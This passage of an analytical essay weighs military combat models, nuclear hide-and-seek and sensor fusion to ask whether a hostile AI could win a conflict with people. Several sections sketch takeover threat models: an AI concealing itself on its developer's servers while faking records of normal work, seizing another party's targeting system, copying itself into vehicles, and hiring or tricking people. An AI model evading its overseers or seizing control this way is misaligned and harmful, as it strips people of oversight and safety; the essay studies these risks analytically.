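A rough clue to the enemy's position can also remove most of the advantage. If the 1,000 blind soldiers learn which tenth of the area the enemy is in, the informed side needs 500 soldiers to match them, up from 50. Weapons that destroy everything over a wide area have a similar effect: a shell that kills everyone in a space a hundred times the size of a man in effect shrinks the search area a hundredfold. If blind gunners could fire such shells as fast as hidden riflemen fire bullets, 1,000 gunners would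 match 5,000 riflemen.

Decoys have the opposite effect, which is one reason RAND, in its analysis of hiding, expects AI to help the hider as well as the finder. In Atkinson and colleagues' model, if a side shoots at random among real targets and decoys, nine decoys for every real target cut its kill rate by 90%. The side would need about 3.2 times as many shooters to compensate.

Deitchman's model also assumes that the side that can't see its enemy never locates it and keeps shooting from the same place. In the Shah-i-Kot valley, the Americans faced a hidden enemy of about equal numbers, and by the formula they should have been helpless. But they could take cover and call in bombs, and the enemy presumably revealed some of its positions by firing.

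Kokotajlo claims that constant tracking would make insurgency impossible. In these terms, the claim is that cameras would turn the ambush back into a Lanchester battle, where both sides aim their fire and the army gets the full benefit of its larger numbers. But the insurgents could still choose where to fight, and terrain can also produce very one-sided results.

Atkinson and colleagues describe a battle near the Lebanese village of Ein-A-Tinna in 1982. An Israeli battalion of 30 tanks, which believed there were no Syrians in the village, came round a sharp bend on a narrow mountain road. About six Syrian tanks hit the first three Israeli tanks one after another, and the battalion retreated. The road allowed only one Israeli tank to shoot at a time, and the battalion would have needed about fifteen times its actual kill rate to make up for the road alone. Better information might have led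 the commander to choose another route, but it wouldn't have let more tanks shoot on this one. More generally, the paper finds that a force gains more from extra units or better weapons than from better targeting, unless its targeting is poor to begin with.

### The value of striking first

Lanchester and Deitchman described steady fire, in which a surprised force loses people gradually and can shoot back. A volley of missiles may destroy a whole fleet before it can fire back. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, developed the salvo model for this kind of fighting in the 1980s. Wills (2022) calls it a standard method for understanding combat with cruise missiles.

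The model assumes that the ships on each side are identical. If *A* ships each fire *m* well-aimed missiles at *B* enemy ships, each enemy ship shoots down *d* missiles, and it takes *h* hits to put a ship out of action, then:

Enemy ships out of action = (*m* × *A* − *d* × *B*) / *h*

Suppose two fleets have four ships each. Every ship fires four missiles, can shoot down two incoming missiles, and is out of action after two hits. When a fleet fires its 16 missiles, the other fleet shoots down eight, and the remaining eight disable all four of its targets. If both fleets fire at once, both lose all their ships, but if one fires first, it wins without being hit.

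Hughes adds information by multiplying the number of missiles fired by "scouting effectiveness", a number between zero and one. If scouting effectiveness is one half, eight of the attackers' missiles are well aimed, and the defence stops them all. At three quarters, 12 are well aimed, four get through, and two ships are put out of action. In this example, only the second half of the information helps the attackers, and it is enough to win the battle. For the kind of information Schreiber studied, the first half was worth much more than the second. The value of a small improvement in an AI system's sensors could therefore depend on how close its attacks already were to overwhelming the defence.

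Striking first matters less when ships can survive more hits. If each ship in the example could take eight hits, the opening salvo would disable only one. The other three would fire 12 missiles back, and four would get through, half the number needed to disable a ship. Hughes warns that battles become unstable when striking power grows faster than the ability to absorb damage, because the weaker side can then win through surprise or luck. He thinks modern warships have moved in that direction since navies gave up heavy armour.

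Hughes's most consistent finding is again about numbers. If one fleet has twice as many ships, each enemy ship needs twice the striking power, defensive firepower and staying power to make the fleets equal. But the basic equation leaves out range, which can make information even more valuable. Hughes points out that a ship is unassailable if its missiles outrange the enemy's, it can reliably detect and track every approaching ship, and its mission lets it keep its distance.

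The U.S. Naval Institute (1991) published a criticism of the equations' assumption that a fleet loses half its defensive firepower when it loses half its ships. This is reasonable when ships shoot down missiles for each other, but a ship that protects itself with electronic jamming or chaff (clouds of metal strips) can keep doing so after other ships have sunk.

The salvo model has its own version of Deitchman's ambush. Armstrong's *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* describes earlier work by a student, Mahon, on ships fighting truck-mounted missile launchers ashore. Mahon assumed that the trucks were fragile and couldn't shoot down incoming missiles but were partly concealed, which gave them some of the protection a ship gets from armour and defensive missiles.

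An AI system that decided faster than people would have its clearest advantage in this kind of battle, because firing a few minutes earlier could decide a fight between equal fleets. It would still need missiles and an enemy that one salvo could disable. Firing first would help less against scattered forces that could survive and shoot back.

### Insurgents among civilians

A blind shot that misses does no harm in Deitchman's ambush model, but in a town it may kill a bystander. Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman of the Naval Postgraduate School modelled a government fighting insurgents who live among the population. With good intelligence the government hits insurgents, but without it the government kills civilians, and anger at their deaths brings the insurgents new recruits. The government can also bring in reinforcements.

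Kress and Szechtman called their model a "best-case scenario" because they chose assumptions that favoured the government. Even so, they found that good intelligence might only contain an insurgency rather than defeat it, according to *Mathematical Model Shows Why Defeating Insurgent Groups Like Taliban is So Difficult* (2009), an announcement from INFORMS, the society that published the paper.

A simplified calculation shows why intelligence matters. Suppose 1,000 insurgents live in a population of 100,000. Half of the government's attacks use good intelligence and always kill an insurgent. The other half kill someone at random, who has a 1% chance of being an insurgent. Of every 100 people killed, about half are insurgents and half are bystanders. If each bystander's death brings in one recruit, the attacks hardly reduce the insurgency. If only a fifth of the attacks use good intelligence,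 about 21 of every 100 people killed are insurgents and 79 are bystanders, so the insurgency grows by about 58.

An insurgency can also settle at a steady size if it becomes harder to find as it shrinks. Attacks reduce its numbers until intelligence is so scarce that new recruits replace the losses.

An AI system with near-perfect tracking would avoid many of these mistakes, so the model somewhat supports the view that better information makes occupation easier. It doesn't show that an occupier could stop people resisting, because people also join insurgencies out of hatred for their rulers, which more accurate killing wouldn't reduce. A system willing to kill the whole population wouldn't need to prevent recruitment, but it would need much more force.

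### What the equations leave out

Most real forces retreat or surrender long before the last soldier dies, and Atkinson and colleagues add this to their model. They consider a force that can't tell which targets are still alive, can bring only a third of its strength into action at first, and withdraws after losing three quarters of it. To break even, it has to be about four times as effective as its enemy or twice as numerous. It would do better if it were willing to accept more losses, and a force made up of machines might keep fighting until all of them were destroyed.

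Schaffer (1968) extended the guerrilla equations to include morale and supporting weapons such as artillery. In his model, soldiers surrender or desert faster when their side is taking heavy casualties or has fewer men than the enemy. He concluded that such models couldn't predict the outcome of an insurgency but could help check whether casualty claims were believable. Taylor says it is easy to write equations for how fire makes soldiers keep their heads down, but that there were no reliable data on how troops behave under fire.

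Supply is easier to model, and some larger simulations reduce a unit's effectiveness when its fuel or ammunition runs low. In the simple equations, everyone can keep shooting until the battle ends and neither side changes its methods. The armies in Ukraine have repeatedly changed theirs when the enemy found a way to counter them. The equations also stop when one side is destroyed, so they can't show whether a government would give in earlier or whether its people would obey the winner.

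Hughes says most analysts agree that the square law fits records of land battles poorly. Defenders on land gain a lot from prepared positions, and an attacker can win by pinning the enemy down without killing many people. He thinks the law suits naval gun battles better, because there is nothing to hide behind at sea.

A model's inputs are an even bigger problem than its equations. Hughes describes a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall that tested two simple naval models on historical battles. The models reproduced the results well when Beall entered what had happened, including which ships fought, when they opened fire, what they aimed at and how often they hit. The hit rates were often lower than expected. Hughes concludes that even the most detailed model can't predict a battle without those facts. An AI planner could run such a model millions of times, but it would still have to guess how well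 its weapons would work and whether its opponent would be ready.

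## Whether people and weapons can still hide from a better finder

Hidden soldiers in the ambush model lose most of their advantage once the enemy has a rough idea of where they are. Cheap satellites, drones and software that searches images might let a modern army locate hidden forces much more precisely than that. Nuclear weapons are the most important case, because a country that can keep even a few of them hidden can still retaliate against an attacker that is stronger in every other way.

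### The case for the finder

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who also disputed Biddle's account of the Gulf War, make the best-known argument that the finder has the advantage in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). Countries have protected their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them and building a lot of them. Lieber and Press think missiles have become accurate enough to destroy most silos. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and by 2017 it had about a 90 per cent chance. If an attacker fired one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 would have survived in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. With two independent warheads per silo, about two would survive in 2017.

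Missile silos can't move, so an attacker doesn't have to search for them. As missiles get more accurate, silos become easier to destroy, and a country's safety depends more on mobile weapons, mainly submarines and the lorries that Russia and China use as missile launchers. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones, unattended ground sensors and faster data processing are making these mobile weapons easier to find too. They still call finding them a major challenge, and they expect the most powerful countries to keep arsenals that can survive an attack, while weaker countries struggle to do so.

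Satellites have improved since then. Many now carry synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from microwave pulses and works at night and through cloud. Chen, in *3 satellites to track all?*, reports that a Chinese radar satellite 35,800 kilometres up observed a 340-metre oil tanker in rough seas, and that a few such satellites might be able to watch important targets worldwide. A mobile launcher is only about 20 metres long, so this satellite threatens aircraft carriers much more than launchers. The Cipher Brief argued in June 2026 that combining radar with ordinary cameras threatens launchers too, because a crew must now hide from both at once.

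Better software may help the finder more than new satellites would. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can look at. China parades its missile launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train an image-recognition system on. The system wouldn't have to pinpoint each launcher. If it narrowed the area where one might be, an attacker could cover that area with nuclear warheads.

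Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost has been the main protection for nuclear forces. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites, undersea drones to follow each submarine the satellites found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

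The tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. At two American rocket companies, research and administration account for roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Production would also have to become much cheaper for costs to fall tenfold, but Pimpale says the forecast doesn't need any progress in robotics. Some of the saving could come from cheaper parts, though someone would still have to build and launch the satellites. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

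### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the best at hiding, because radar barely penetrates seawater and navies have to rely mostly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. Stefanick (*Undersea nuclear forces*, 2025) points out that American missile submarines can operate across tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect and stay closer to home, where their own ships, aircraft and mines can threaten anything searching for them. Stefanick thinks new technology is more likely to protect missile submarines than to endanger them over the next 20 years, partly because sensors are much easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than near an enemy's.

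Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that people expect to expose submarines. Sanchez found that only one of them, using AI to process sounds from underwater microphones, improved detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. This conflicts with Pimpale's claim that satellite lasers could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather.

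The laser claim is doubtful because water blocks so much light. Suppose the water is clear enough that half the light survives every 15 metres. A pulse that travels down 200 metres and back is halved about 27 times, so roughly one part in 100 million returns, even if the submarine reflects all the light that reaches it. If the submarine dives another 50 metres, the signal becomes 100 times weaker. AI could make the satellites cheaper and the detectors better, but the water would still weaken the signal by the same amount.

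The strongest evidence that a better finder can succeed at sea dates from the Cold War. Lieber and Press say that during parts of it the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet submarines were noisy then and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy accepts that the United States tracked them well, but doubts that it could ever have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal at once. A submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses one has probably failed. The hunt has also become harder in one respect, because the United States has fewer nuclear-powered attack submarines, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

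Mobile launchers are in more danger, since they have to use roads and satellites can see roads. In *Hide and Seek* (2021), MacDonald simulated how well radar satellites could track them and found that it would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. If Pimpale is right about costs, that might fall to a few tens of billions, which a large country could easily afford. But MacDonald found that the satellites were vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available. Nikita Lalwani, who was interviewed with Winter-Levy, suggests hanging nets over roads, building decoys and, in a war, shooting at the satellites.

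Ordinary traffic also hides launchers. If 100 launchers are among 100,000 other lorries, software that classifies 99 per cent of both correctly finds 99 launchers but also raises 1,000 false alarms, so only 9 per cent of its alarms are real. If a second, equally accurate sensor checks every lorry and makes its mistakes independently, both sensors flag 98 launchers and only ten other lorries. Combining sensors works much less well against a decoy built to fool both.

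### How a finder combines its clues

The American general Ronald Fogleman predicted in 1996 that it would become possible by 2025 to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that such predictions keep failing for reasons that better computers won't remove. Most of Geist's reasons concern information fusion, which for a missile lorry would go roughly like this:

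1. A radar satellite detects a large metal object on a forest road, and a ground sensor hears a heavy engine.
2. Software puts both reports on the same map and corrects for the time between them.
3. It works out whether the two reports came from the same vehicle.
4. If they did, it combines them and gives more weight to the more precise one. If one report puts the lorry 10 kilometres along the road, give or take two, and the other puts it at 13, give or take one, the best estimate is 12.4, give or take 0.9.
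5. It predicts where the lorry will go next and starts again when another report comes in.

The third step causes most of the problems. If the engine belonged to a timber lorry, the careful average in step four describes a vehicle that doesn't exist. The fifth step is harder when reports are rare, because a lorry that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres after half an hour, and four times that after an hour. The area is much smaller if the lorry keeps to roads.

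Finabel (2026), a European military research body, describes software that simulates many possible paths for a submarine and gives each one a probability. Suppose the submarine is equally likely to be on a northern or a southern path, and a microphone would pick it up 80 per cent of the time on the northern path and 20 per cent on the southern one. If the microphone picks it up, the northern path becomes 80 per cent likely.

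Now suppose the submarine's navy has installed a nearby loudspeaker that plays a recording of the submarine 80 per cent of the time, wherever the submarine is. The microphone now picks up a sound almost all the time, and a sound means only a 53 per cent chance that the submarine is on the northern path. The finder loses nearly all the information, even if it knows exactly how often the loudspeaker plays. It could recover the information by using a microphone good enough to distinguish the recording from the submarine, but the navy could then improve the recording.

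### Why the hider starts with more information

A navy knows where its own submarines are, but a finder has to infer their location from data that may be noisy, incomplete or fake. Geist and Blumenthal think AI will increase the hider's advantage. A hider can record its own forces in as much detail as it likes, train a model on the recordings and use it to produce convincing false signals. It can also mix fakes into its real radio traffic, which leaves the finder without clean examples to learn from. Their "fog of war machines" would use these methods to plan decoys and signals automatically.

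The false signals don't have to look like anything recognizable. Geist and Blumenthal describe a computer-generated picture that seems at first to show an ordinary room but contains no object that anyone can name. An army might arrange its decoys, radio traffic and real vehicles to confuse a sensor network in the same way, so that neither people nor software could make sense of the data.

In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, Lin (2025) adds that the hider can simulate the attack it fears and test different countermeasures, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which ones it will meet. The 2026 RAND report by Burdette and others advises American forces to use AI for deception, but Geist is one of its authors, so it is not independent support for his view.

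In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, another RAND team, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), studied ways to make objects invisible to military image-recognition software, such as specially designed patterns. They found that many would be infeasible in practice, partly because the hider would need to know too much about the software. Older tricks such as nets and dummy vehicles require less knowledge of the software, and Ukraine and Russia both use them. But decoys take money and people away from the fighting, and Geist and Blumenthal warn that a deception is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it.

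The hider knows the truth about its own forces but may not know what the finder knows. Germany never learned that Britain was reading its codes, and Hezbollah didn't know that its pagers contained explosives. A finder that can read the hider's orders can skip most of the work of fusion, and decoys won't fool it if the orders list them. Winter-Levy mentions that one way AI might help to find submarines is by hacking the systems that countries use to communicate with them. For an AI system that is very good at breaking into computers, this may be more promising than watching the ocean.

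### Whether fusion is too hard to compute

Geist's other argument comes from theoretical computer science. Each new sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield but also gives the computer more data to fit together. Geist argues that this work can grow faster than anyone can add computers. Computer scientists usually call this kind of difficulty NP-hardness.

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which someone can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe that none exists, a belief written as P ≠ NP.

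The matching in step three shows how fusion becomes NP-hard. If two satellite images show the same ten lorries, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the lorries in one image to those in the other, but a well-known method finds the best match quickly without trying them all. With three images there are about 13 trillion ways, and finding the best match is NP-hard in general if the score for each lorry depends on all three images together.

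NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so this doesn't show that typical cases are hard. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. Lin accepts that fusion may work well on ordinary battlefields, but asks whether a designer could promise a commander that the worst case will never come up. A hider might try to create one by having dozens of identical lorries repeatedly meet and separate. But this would need a lot of lorries, and one clear photograph of a number plate could undo the work, because extra data can make the calculation easier as well as harder.

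The finder may also accept an approximate answer. Some methods guarantee a result within a known factor of the best one, and Lin gives a factor of two as an example. That guarantee covers the score of the match, so it doesn't mean that the missiles will land within twice the ideal distance. An approximate answer would be good enough to choose which forest to search, but much less reassuring to someone who had to destroy every launcher within minutes. Geist and Blumenthal add that a deceiver might exploit the mistakes of a particular approximation.

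The whole argument also depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody had proved by early December 2026. A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has already proved false. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem in logic, takes exponential time, meaning roughly that adding a fixed number of variables always doubles the work. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a proof that a computer has checked line by line, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

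The refutation shows that methods that aren't "fast" can still differ greatly in speed, though it doesn't make NP-hard problems easy. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, a computer that is twice as fast can handle a problem only one unit larger in the same time. If a method takes 2 to the power of √*n* steps, which still doesn't count as fast, a problem of size 1,000 takes about 3 billion steps, and doubling the computer's speed allows a problem about 64 units larger. Nobody has shown that battlefield fusion can be done that quickly. But NP-hardness alone doesn't establish how fast the work grows, so it isn't enough to show that more computing can't help.

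Geist's argument that the data may be false is therefore stronger than his argument from NP-hardness, because even a computer that could solve every NP-hard problem instantly would only find the best explanation of the data it had.

### What no computer can recover

Even a finder with unlimited computing power can't recover information that never reaches its sensors. Suppose two identical lorries drive into a tunnel, one carrying a missile, and two identical lorries drive out. If nothing about their weight, sound or driving tells them apart, the finder can only give each a 50 per cent chance of carrying the missile. It could still attack both, so the uncertainty protects the hider only if it makes the attack too expensive or too slow.

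Chaos sets a different limit, because small errors in a chaotic system grow until a forecast is no better than a guess. The research group AI Impacts argued in 2023 that this limits what even a superintelligence could predict. If the error in a storm's predicted position doubles every day, an error of one metre today will grow to about 1,000 kilometres after 20 days. A finder that measures the storm's position a thousand times more precisely, to within a millimetre, gains only ten more days before the error is that large. In real weather, errors of different sizes grow at different speeds, but better measurement still brings diminishing returns.

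An attacker couldn't know months ahead which nights would be cloudy, which would help a missile crew that plans to move under cloud. This would help much less during the attack itself, because a finder that can keep watching can correct its estimate every few minutes and doesn't need a long forecast. An AI system that could close roads or cut off fuel might also limit a launcher's movements without predicting them.

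### Scuds in 1991 and decoys in 1999

The standard example of successful hiding is Iraq's use of mobile Scud missile launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired about 90 Scuds at Israel and the Gulf states, mostly from these launchers. Crews hid the launchers under bridges and in culverts, drove them out at night and left within about ten minutes of firing. The coalition controlled the air and made roughly 1,500 strikes on targets connected with the missiles, although most of these hit factories and fixed sites. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey later could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any.

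The coalition often knew roughly where a launcher was. Aircrews on patrol saw a missile being fired on 42 occasions, but they managed to find a target and attack it only eight times. Some of what they hit was probably decoys or ordinary lorries.

But the hunt did reduce the number of launches, apparently because the crews spent more time hiding. Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first ten days and fewer than two a day after that. This helped the coalition, but a similar reduction would not make it safe to attack a nuclear power. One of the late missiles hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers with a conventional warhead, and a nuclear warhead would have killed far more.

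Eight years later, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make its forces leave Kosovo. When the campaign ended, American officials said aircraft had destroyed about 120 tanks, and NATO later reduced the figure to 93. Newsweek reported in 2000 that Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found only 14. The true number is uncertain, because the Yugoslav army could have removed some wrecks. Its soldiers had built fake artillery from logs and old wheels, and protected a bridge by building a fake one nearby from plastic sheeting. NATO pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid missiles, which made the fakes harder to recognise.

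Although NATO controlled the air, Yugoslav forces hid from its aircraft and drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of Kosovo, which the bombing was meant to stop. President Slobodan Milošević still gave in. Historians disagree about why, but the loss of Russian support and the possibility of a ground invasion probably both mattered. NATO had also been bombing bridges, oil refineries and the power grid, which couldn't be hidden the way the army hid its tanks. In early May, NATO cut off electricity to about 70 per cent of Serbia by dropping fine conductive fibres on switching stations.

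A lorry or a tank would probably be harder to hide today than in either of these cases. In 1991 a pilot had to spot a launcher at night from a fast jet, whereas a drone can now circle over the same road for a day. But Iran was still firing missiles weeks into the 2026 war, despite facing two of the best-equipped air forces in the world.

### What can hide and what can't

Small things that can move have the best chance of hiding, and large things that need a constant supply of something have the worst:

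| Target | What hides it | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarine at sea | Quiet machinery, a huge search area | Noise, trips in and out of port |
| Mobile missile launcher | Nets, tunnels, decoys, other traffic | Roads, radio messages, firing |
| A few people in remote country | Small numbers, few needs | Phones, fires, informers |
| Stored copy of an AI model | Fits on a few hard drives | Network traffic when someone copies it |
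| Missile silo | Nothing once satellites have mapped it | Fixed position |
| Power station, chip plant or large data centre | Very little | Size, heat, power lines, deliveries |

A chip plant takes years to build and depends on regular deliveries of chemicals, gases and spare parts. A data centre that uses 100 megawatts needs as much electricity as about 80,000 American homes, and nearly all of it turns into heat that has to be removed. People couldn't keep such places secret from an AI system that had access to satellite images, or even to planning documents. An AI system would have the same problem hiding them from people.

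Putting a data centre underwater would partly hide it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that satellite cameras and radar cannot directly detect one while it is running. Microphones might, depending on the local geography and how hard the owner tries to prevent it. But satellites can watch the shipyard that builds the data centre. They can also spot the ship that lowers it into the sea, especially if the ship has switched off its transponder, and this would show where to start searching.

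An AI system would probably do better to hide inside data centres that everyone already knows about. Investigators could easily find the building and still not know which of its thousands of processors were doing something they shouldn't. Karnofsky's AIs hide this way when they stay on their developer's servers and fake the signs of normal work. The AI then has most of the advantages that Geist gives to hiders, since it knows what it is doing and can produce false records. But unlike NATO's pilots over Kosovo, the people searching own the building and can turn off the power.

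## Whether an AI could supply the skill as well as the sensors

Biddle's evidence suggests that armies with superb sensors still need skilled troops to win with few casualties. This is reassuring about AI only if the skill has to come from people. An AI system that supplied both the sensors and the skill would have the combination that destroyed the Republican Guard in 1991, so Biddle's findings would be a reason to fear it more.

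### Weisiger's case against a decisive AI

In November 2025, Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, applied the military argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and asked how much a country would gain by having it first. Weisiger expects real gains but few easy victories, and doubts the value of both better and faster decisions, for different reasons.

An opponent can limit the value of better decisions by being unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads, and the defender has enough troops to block only one. If the defender tosses a coin to choose, the attacker gets through half the time, however clever he is. Prepared troops who spread out, use cover and give up ground to gain time are also very hard to break through, and Weisiger thinks no amount of cleverness would change that. If an AGI could simulate the battle accurately,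 it might find the way through that loses the fewest machines, but it would still lose a lot of them.

Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots, especially when it is new, because current AI can solve hard problems and then fail at easy ones. Something similar happened in the board game Go in 2023, when Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program far better than any professional. He used a weakness that another program had found, slowly surrounding a large group of his opponent's stones while playing moves elsewhere as a distraction.

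Weisiger thinks an AGI would most plausibly outdo people at cyberattack. But Russia's cyberattacks never disabled Ukraine, even though Russia had every reason to use its whole cyber arsenal. Russia's record is a weaker guide to what an AI could do now than when Weisiger wrote, because AI models have since broken into the AI Security Institute's hardened practice network.

Weisiger concedes that fast drone swarms could overwhelm local defences and that near-total surveillance could remove the conditions that make attacking so difficult. But Weisiger argues that enemies would find countermeasures, as both sides in Ukraine have, and that the AGI's machines would need constant replacement. Much of the benefit of speed should also arrive with AI well short of AGI, so the other side would probably have fast machines too.

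Even a complete victory might not bring political control. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well written, could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and notes that nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons. The winners in these examples wanted something from the losers. The United States, for instance, wanted Afghans to run a government that would survive after the Americans left. An AI system that wanted only land and power stations might need much less cooperation, at least once it had robots to do the work.

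Weisiger's most reassuring conclusions are about well-armed, competent opponents. Weisiger expects the gap between armies that use AI well and armies that don't to grow, and thinks the 2003 Iraq War already showed that an unprepared army should not fight an elite one conventionally. People facing a hostile AI might be in Iraq's position rather than that of a competent great power.

### How much of skill is thinking

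The best reply to Weisiger starts from Biddle's examples. The Republican Guard made errors in 1991 such as ignoring silent observation posts. It could have avoided most of them with the equipment it had, if its officers had known what to do and made sure their men did it. Planning, coordinating and learning from mistakes are mental work, and an advanced AI might do them better than people.

An AI might also make fewer mistakes than its human opponents, who get tired, forget things and argue. The 73 Easting runs suggest that correcting only some of a defender's mistakes may help very little. If people have to defend themselves almost perfectly to survive a skilled and well-equipped attacker, they may not manage it.

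Some evidence about planning comes from DASH, a series of experiments the US Air Force ran in 2025, in which software and human staff both drew up plans for simulated battles. In the second experiment, AI produced plans about 400 times faster than people did, but some of the plans wouldn't have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, reports that in the third experiment the software took less than a minute and 97 per cent of the best tools' plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were workable.

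The 97 per cent figure is for the best tools, and one officer who took part called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions". The simulation also couldn't represent weather properly, so staff had to announce an airfield closure manually. More importantly, the figures measure how often a plan looked workable, not how often it would have beaten an enemy. But planning is a large part of force employment, and in this test the machines were already better at it than trained officers.

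Other parts of skill depend much less on thinking, as the tasks facing a tank force show:

| Task | What an AI could contribute | What else the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to dig in | Studying the ground and the likely routes | Accurate maps, or somebody on the spot |
| Digging the pits | Very little | Excavators, fuel and hours of work |
| Hitting a moving tank | Aiming software | A working gun, sights and ammunition |
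| Noticing that an outpost has gone silent | Nearly everything | Radios that usually work |
| Getting tanks, infantry and artillery to arrive together | Timetables and new routes | Units that can move and will obey |

A brilliant commander can't quickly make up for poor training if the force consists of people. Iraqi tank crews who had hardly ever fired their guns would still have missed with an AI giving the orders. An AI system that hired or tricked people into fighting for it would have the same problem.

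When robots do the work, software can replace some of the training people would need. Russia's Rubikon drone unit probably got worse when Russia expanded it quickly, because good pilots take time to train. An AI that had learned to fly one drone well could fly ten thousand equally well, provided it had the drones, batteries, spare parts and a way to repair them. An AI could therefore supply much of the skill, though this argument is strongest for a system that already controls many machines.

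### What an AI would not know

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology and former US Navy intelligence officer, thinks AI makes people more important in war. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which he wrote with the economist Avi Goldfarb, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as how many civilian deaths would be too many.

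Machines do best when data is plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics, while people do best at work such as strategy, where data is scarce and the judgment is difficult. Automation becomes dangerous when the goal is clear but the data is poor, because the machine may act confidently on a mistake. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to feed an AI false data, or to change the problem once the AI has become good at solving it. For example, an army whose tanks are easy to recognise might send its soldiers forward on motorcycles.

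In the 2026 attack on Iran, the Maven system picked out possible targets and Claude helped planners sort and rank them. In an article republished by Georgia Tech (2026), Lindsay argues that this worked only because the United States had spent decades learning how to collect intelligence, choose targets and assess damage, and because many people kept the process running. An earlier American system, Igloo White, used a central computer to direct bombing of North Vietnamese supply routes, but Vietnamese decoys often fooled it.

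Lindsay's point about judgment doesn't carry over well to an AI takeover. An army has to work out what its government wants, what its allies will tolerate and what the law allows, but the takeover scenario assumes a system that already has a goal and ignores allies and the law. Lindsay also says that AI systems intrinsically have no preferences. Anyone who accepts this has to reject most takeover arguments, whatever the military evidence shows. Goldfarb and Lindsay were also writing about prediction software, and AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks by themselves.

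The point about data applies much better to a hostile AI. One with a clear goal and poor data would fit Goldfarb and Lindsay's description of dangerous automation. For instance, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were wrong about how their own test worked. A mistake like that can still hurt people, but it can also expose a plan that depends on secrecy.

Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment argues on a Lawfare podcast that AI targeting needs surveillance networks, data pipelines, battle management software and weapons, which take decades and billions of dollars to build. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI that starts with only a few rented servers could soon fight like the United States. The argument is weaker if the AI can take over a targeting system that somebody else has built.

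The 2026 RAND report examined whether AI would let one commander direct everything from headquarters. According to ScienceBlog, the report predicts that armies will keep "mission command", in which senior officers set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. AI makes both levels more capable, but each still knows things the other doesn't. A lieutenant may know that a bridge is too damaged for tanks, while headquarters knows that another division needs the road. The RAND team thinks the limit is the information available at headquarters, and greater intelligence there wouldn't remove it.

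This finding doesn't show that the local commander has to be human. An AI could put a copy of itself in every vehicle, and each copy could see the bridge and decide what to do. When jamming cuts the radio, the copies might guess each other's intentions better than human officers do, because they share the same training. They still wouldn't know what their sensors couldn't pick up, such as which villagers were lying to them. Local people would keep an advantage, but a smaller one than if the AI directed everything from a distant data centre.

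### Chess without a queen

In chess, we can measure how much material a given amount of skill is worth, which is rarely possible in war. Strong players often give weaker ones "odds" by starting without some of their pieces. Both players see the whole board, so neither has a sensing advantage, and the stronger one has to make up for the missing pieces by thinking better.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal describes playing against Stockfish 14, a chess program far stronger than any human. A chess master is rated about 2200, and the world's best player about 2850. titotal was rated about 1100, and Stockfish about 3550. Under the rating formula, titotal had roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning with equal pieces.

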